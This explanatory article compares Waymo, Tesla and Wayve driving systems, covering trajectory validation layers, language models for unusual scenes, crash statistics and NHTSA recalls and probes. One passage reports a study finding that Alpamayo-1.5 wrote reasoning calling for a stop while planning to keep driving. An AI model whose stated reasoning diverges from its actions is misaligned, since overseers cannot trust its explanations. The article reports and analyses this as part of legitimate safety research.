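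Tesla used to build its system from separate modules too, because they were easier to debug, but it now uses an end-to-end network that relies on cameras alone. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who says the company switched because "codifying human values was really difficult". In the quoted remarks, Elluswamy does not say whether an independent program can veto the network's trajectories.

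Wayve trains a single network for the whole driving task and designs it to work without detailed maps and with many combinations of sensors. According to *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, the system also produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths through it. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Lee could find no details of how it works.

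### How a validation layer checks a trajectory

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the validation layer as a separate AI-based system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo hasn't published the procedure, but a check of this kind can work as follows:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds.
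2. The checker calculates whether the car can follow it. A bend of radius $r$ at speed $v$ requires a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$. At 15 metres per second, a 25-metre radius requires 9 metres per second squared, which is more than tyres can provide on a wet road.
3. The checker predicts where other road users will be at each moment and looks for overlaps with the car, including a safety margin.
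4. It compares the trajectory with traffic rules, for example by looking for a red light before the next stop line.
5. If the trajectory passes every test, the controller follows it. Otherwise the car uses another proposal or a fallback, such as braking in its lane.

Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres per second behind the cyclist who is about to swing out round the parked van. The planner proposes overtaking her immediately. The checker predicts that she will move a metre to the side, finds that her position and the car's would overlap in 2.5 seconds, and rejects the plan. The planner's second proposal is to brake at 3 metres per second squared to match her speed and stay behind her, so the checker accepts it.

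Such a check is most useful when perception is right and the planner is wrong, as in many of the NeuroNCAP crashes. But the simple braking rule in those tests helped only with stationary vehicles, so a checker also needs good predictions. It must also have a safe alternative to the plan it rejects.

If the perception system misses a pedestrian, a checker that uses the same list of objects will approve a trajectory that would hit her. Suppose the planner produces a dangerous plan in one of every 10,000 difficult situations, and the checker misses one dangerous plan in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million difficult situations. If half of the dangerous plans come from perception failures that also make the checker miss them, one gets through about once in 20,000.

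The checker therefore needs its own perception, and preferably different sensors, to protect against such failures. Waymo calls its layer independent, but also says that the world decoder produces signals for trajectory validation. It has not disclosed how much of the perception system the planner and the checker share.

False alarms limit how strict a checker can be. If the planner proposes ten trajectories a second and the checker wrongly rejects one in 10,000, the car will have a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Braking hard each time would make a rear-end collision more likely.

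### Language models for unfamiliar scenes

Some trajectories are dangerous even though they stay within physical limits and avoid collisions. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, so a collision check could approve driving past the flames. Waymo trained its driving VLM using Google's Gemini, which has learned about fires from far more than driving data. The VLM can signal that the car should take another route or turn around. Waymo presents this as an illustration and gives no figures for how often such signals help or mislead.

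Waymo also said in its August post that these models are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. An earlier Waymo prototype, EMMA, used a Gemini-based model to turn camera images directly into trajectories. Its developers reported poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements. Waymo therefore leaves immediate reactions, such as braking for someone who steps out from behind a parked car, to the faster sensor fusion encoder.

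NVIDIA's model in *Alpamayo-R1* writes out its reasoning as part of planning. On difficult scenes, its planned paths were up to 12% more accurate than those of a version that produced only trajectories. Reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning quality, as graded by another AI model, by 45%, and the consistency between its reasoning and its actions by 37%. In a test car, it took 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, and a car moving at 15 metres per second travels about 1.5 metres in that time. Some models that reason in words can therefore avoid the delay that Waymo describes.

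Better explanations don't guarantee better driving, however. Cercola and colleagues found that the later Alpamayo-1.5 could produce text calling for a stop and still plan to keep driving.

Another difficulty is continuing to obey a signal once the person who gave it is out of sight, as a Waymo crash in May 2026 illustrates. The robotaxi correctly stopped when one of the police officers directing traffic at a junction signalled. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977*, a copy of a crash report from Austin, probably describes the same collision. It gives the robotaxi's speed as 8 mph and lists no injuries.

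### The dispute over unified systems

Waymo argued in an August post that a pure end-to-end system, from pixels to steering, risks "black box" failures that engineers can't easily explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, went further in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, saying the company had found that such systems could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo did not release the test results behind this statement with the post or the interview.

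In the post, Waymo also calls it a "false summit" to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one by improving it. Waymo argues that a supervising human can smooth over awkward situations, so the developer never finds out how the car would have handled them alone. This is a good reason not to treat supervised miles as proof of driverless safety, but it doesn't rule out that a system developed under supervision could later pass driverless tests.

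The best argument for a unified system is that nobody can write down everything that matters in driving. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts much of this. He told Lee that no list of variables is enough to make a good driver, so Waymo's networks learn their own descriptions of objects.

Wayve also applies the argument to safety rules. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict, whereas people stay safe by becoming more cautious. Wayve also says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without mapping them first. Both Tesla and Wayve expect simple, unified networks to gain the most from more data and computing power, and Tesla can collect examples of rare events from its very large fleet.

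Each company's position suits its business. Waymo has spent more than 15 years on driverless technology, and Axios points out that the standards it recommends would favour its head start. Tesla has sold millions of cars without laser scanners and needs investors to believe that software can make its cars autonomous. Wayve wants to license one system to many carmakers and has raised $2.8 billion. Nissan, one of Wayve's customers, is still assessing the system's safety. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced" but finds it hard to see how it makes decisions.

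Lee argues that the designs are more alike than the companies suggest. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which a system with modules can still use. If Waymo removed its sensor fusion encoder, Lee writes, the remaining network would closely resemble those of Tesla and Wayve. He also suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modular parts of their systems. This is plausible, but he had to infer some of it because the companies disclose so little. Waymo also still differs from Tesla in using laser scanners and detailed maps.

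The black-box argument supports independent checks more strongly than it counts against unified networks, because a validation layer can check a planner's trajectories whether or not the planner is a unified network. A unified network may not provide a reliable list of objects for the check, but a separate perception system could.

### What the crash records measure

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash data of the three companies. The table gives crashes per million miles up to June 2026, regardless of who was at fault.

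| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The benchmark covers everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the areas where Waymo operates, including drunk and distracted drivers, but excludes freeways. It therefore compares Waymo with existing traffic, not with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most. Injury crash rates differ greatly by location, with a benchmark of 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

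Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%. The large reduction in serious-injury crashes doesn't depend on such a correction, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58. If chance kept that number low and nine were more typical, the reduction would still be about 84%.

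The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%.

Waymo's researchers developed these methods in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. A 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles, and a 2025 paper covered 56.7 million. Waymo says that in the 2025 study its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark. The figure is now 93%, over almost five times the distance. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the government, and it publishes the data others need to repeat the calculations.

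Tesla has repeatedly and publicly claimed that FSD is far safer than human driving. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind these claims weak and misleading. Even accurate figures for supervised FSD would measure the software and its human supervisor together. Tesla's record without supervision is much shorter. Electrek reported in the summer of 2026 that Tesla had confirmed only 380,000 miles without supervision. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, where Tesla launched its robotaxis, human drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no injury crashes would prove little. Wayve's robotaxi service is too new for a useful comparison.

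None of these records isolates the effect of end-to-end learning. Waymo's cars have laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and remote staff, and they operate in selected areas. Most Teslas with FSD have only cameras and a human supervisor, and their owners choose where to drive. Waymo also trains its networks end to end, so its low crash rate isn't evidence against that method. To measure the effect of the design, researchers would have to test different planners in the same car, with the same sensors, on the same roads.

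### Recalls and investigations

Some weaknesses that don't show up in crash rates on city streets can appear in recall reports. When carmakers issue a recall, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety, publishes their own accounts of the safety defects. For a self-driving car, a recall usually means new software or limits on where the car may drive.

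Traffic must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Waymo issued a recall because some of its cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and the software in some cars then determined that the car was blocking the bus and should move.

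This partly supports Wayve's warning about programmed rules. It also shows the value of a system that engineers can inspect, since Waymo identified the cause within weeks and updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025. But most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened after the update. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

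A flood in April 2026 exposed a different weakness, in how a car responds to a hazard it has detected. An empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, as WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports. As a first remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely while it developed a permanent one.

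Roadworks on freeways have been harder to fix. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars entered construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, seven of them by driving between the cones that closed a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to the system either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A validation layer with independent perception might catch either error, but the report doesn't mention whether Waymo's layer checked these trajectories.

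Waymo updated the software in June and returned to freeways, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. California barred them from its freeways in November, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then issued a second recall over closed lanes and was still developing a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. The crash comparison would be of little use for assessing this problem because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

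In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Recordings of careful driving rarely contain this hazard. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. That would have removed at least seven eighths of the car's kinetic energy. Waymo argues that an attentive human would have hit the child at a considerably higher speed. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board have opened inquiries.

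NHTSA's most advanced investigation of FSD concerns poor visibility. NHTSA's *PE24031 Close Resume* lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and moves the case to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes findings that FSD did not detect that glare, fog or dust was impairing its cameras or warn the driver until immediately before the crashes, and that it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A validation layer that relied on the same cameras could have missed those vehicles too. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA was still requesting information from Tesla in July 2026.

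A separate NHTSA investigation concerns traffic laws. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* says the agency was examining 62 complaints by December 2025, including reports of cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA's *PE25012 Open Resume* adds that some cars appeared to change into an oncoming lane with little time for the driver to intervene.

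NHTSA is also reviewing Tesla's robotaxis. In October 2026 it began evaluating a petition that accuses them of speeding in school zones, according to its *DP26010 Open Resume* (2026). The petition is based on three videos, and no crashes were reported. In September 2026 Tesla started commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over if the software makes a mistake. NHTSA has opened an audit of how Tesla certified that these cars meet federal safety standards, according to its *AQ26002 Open Resume* (2026).
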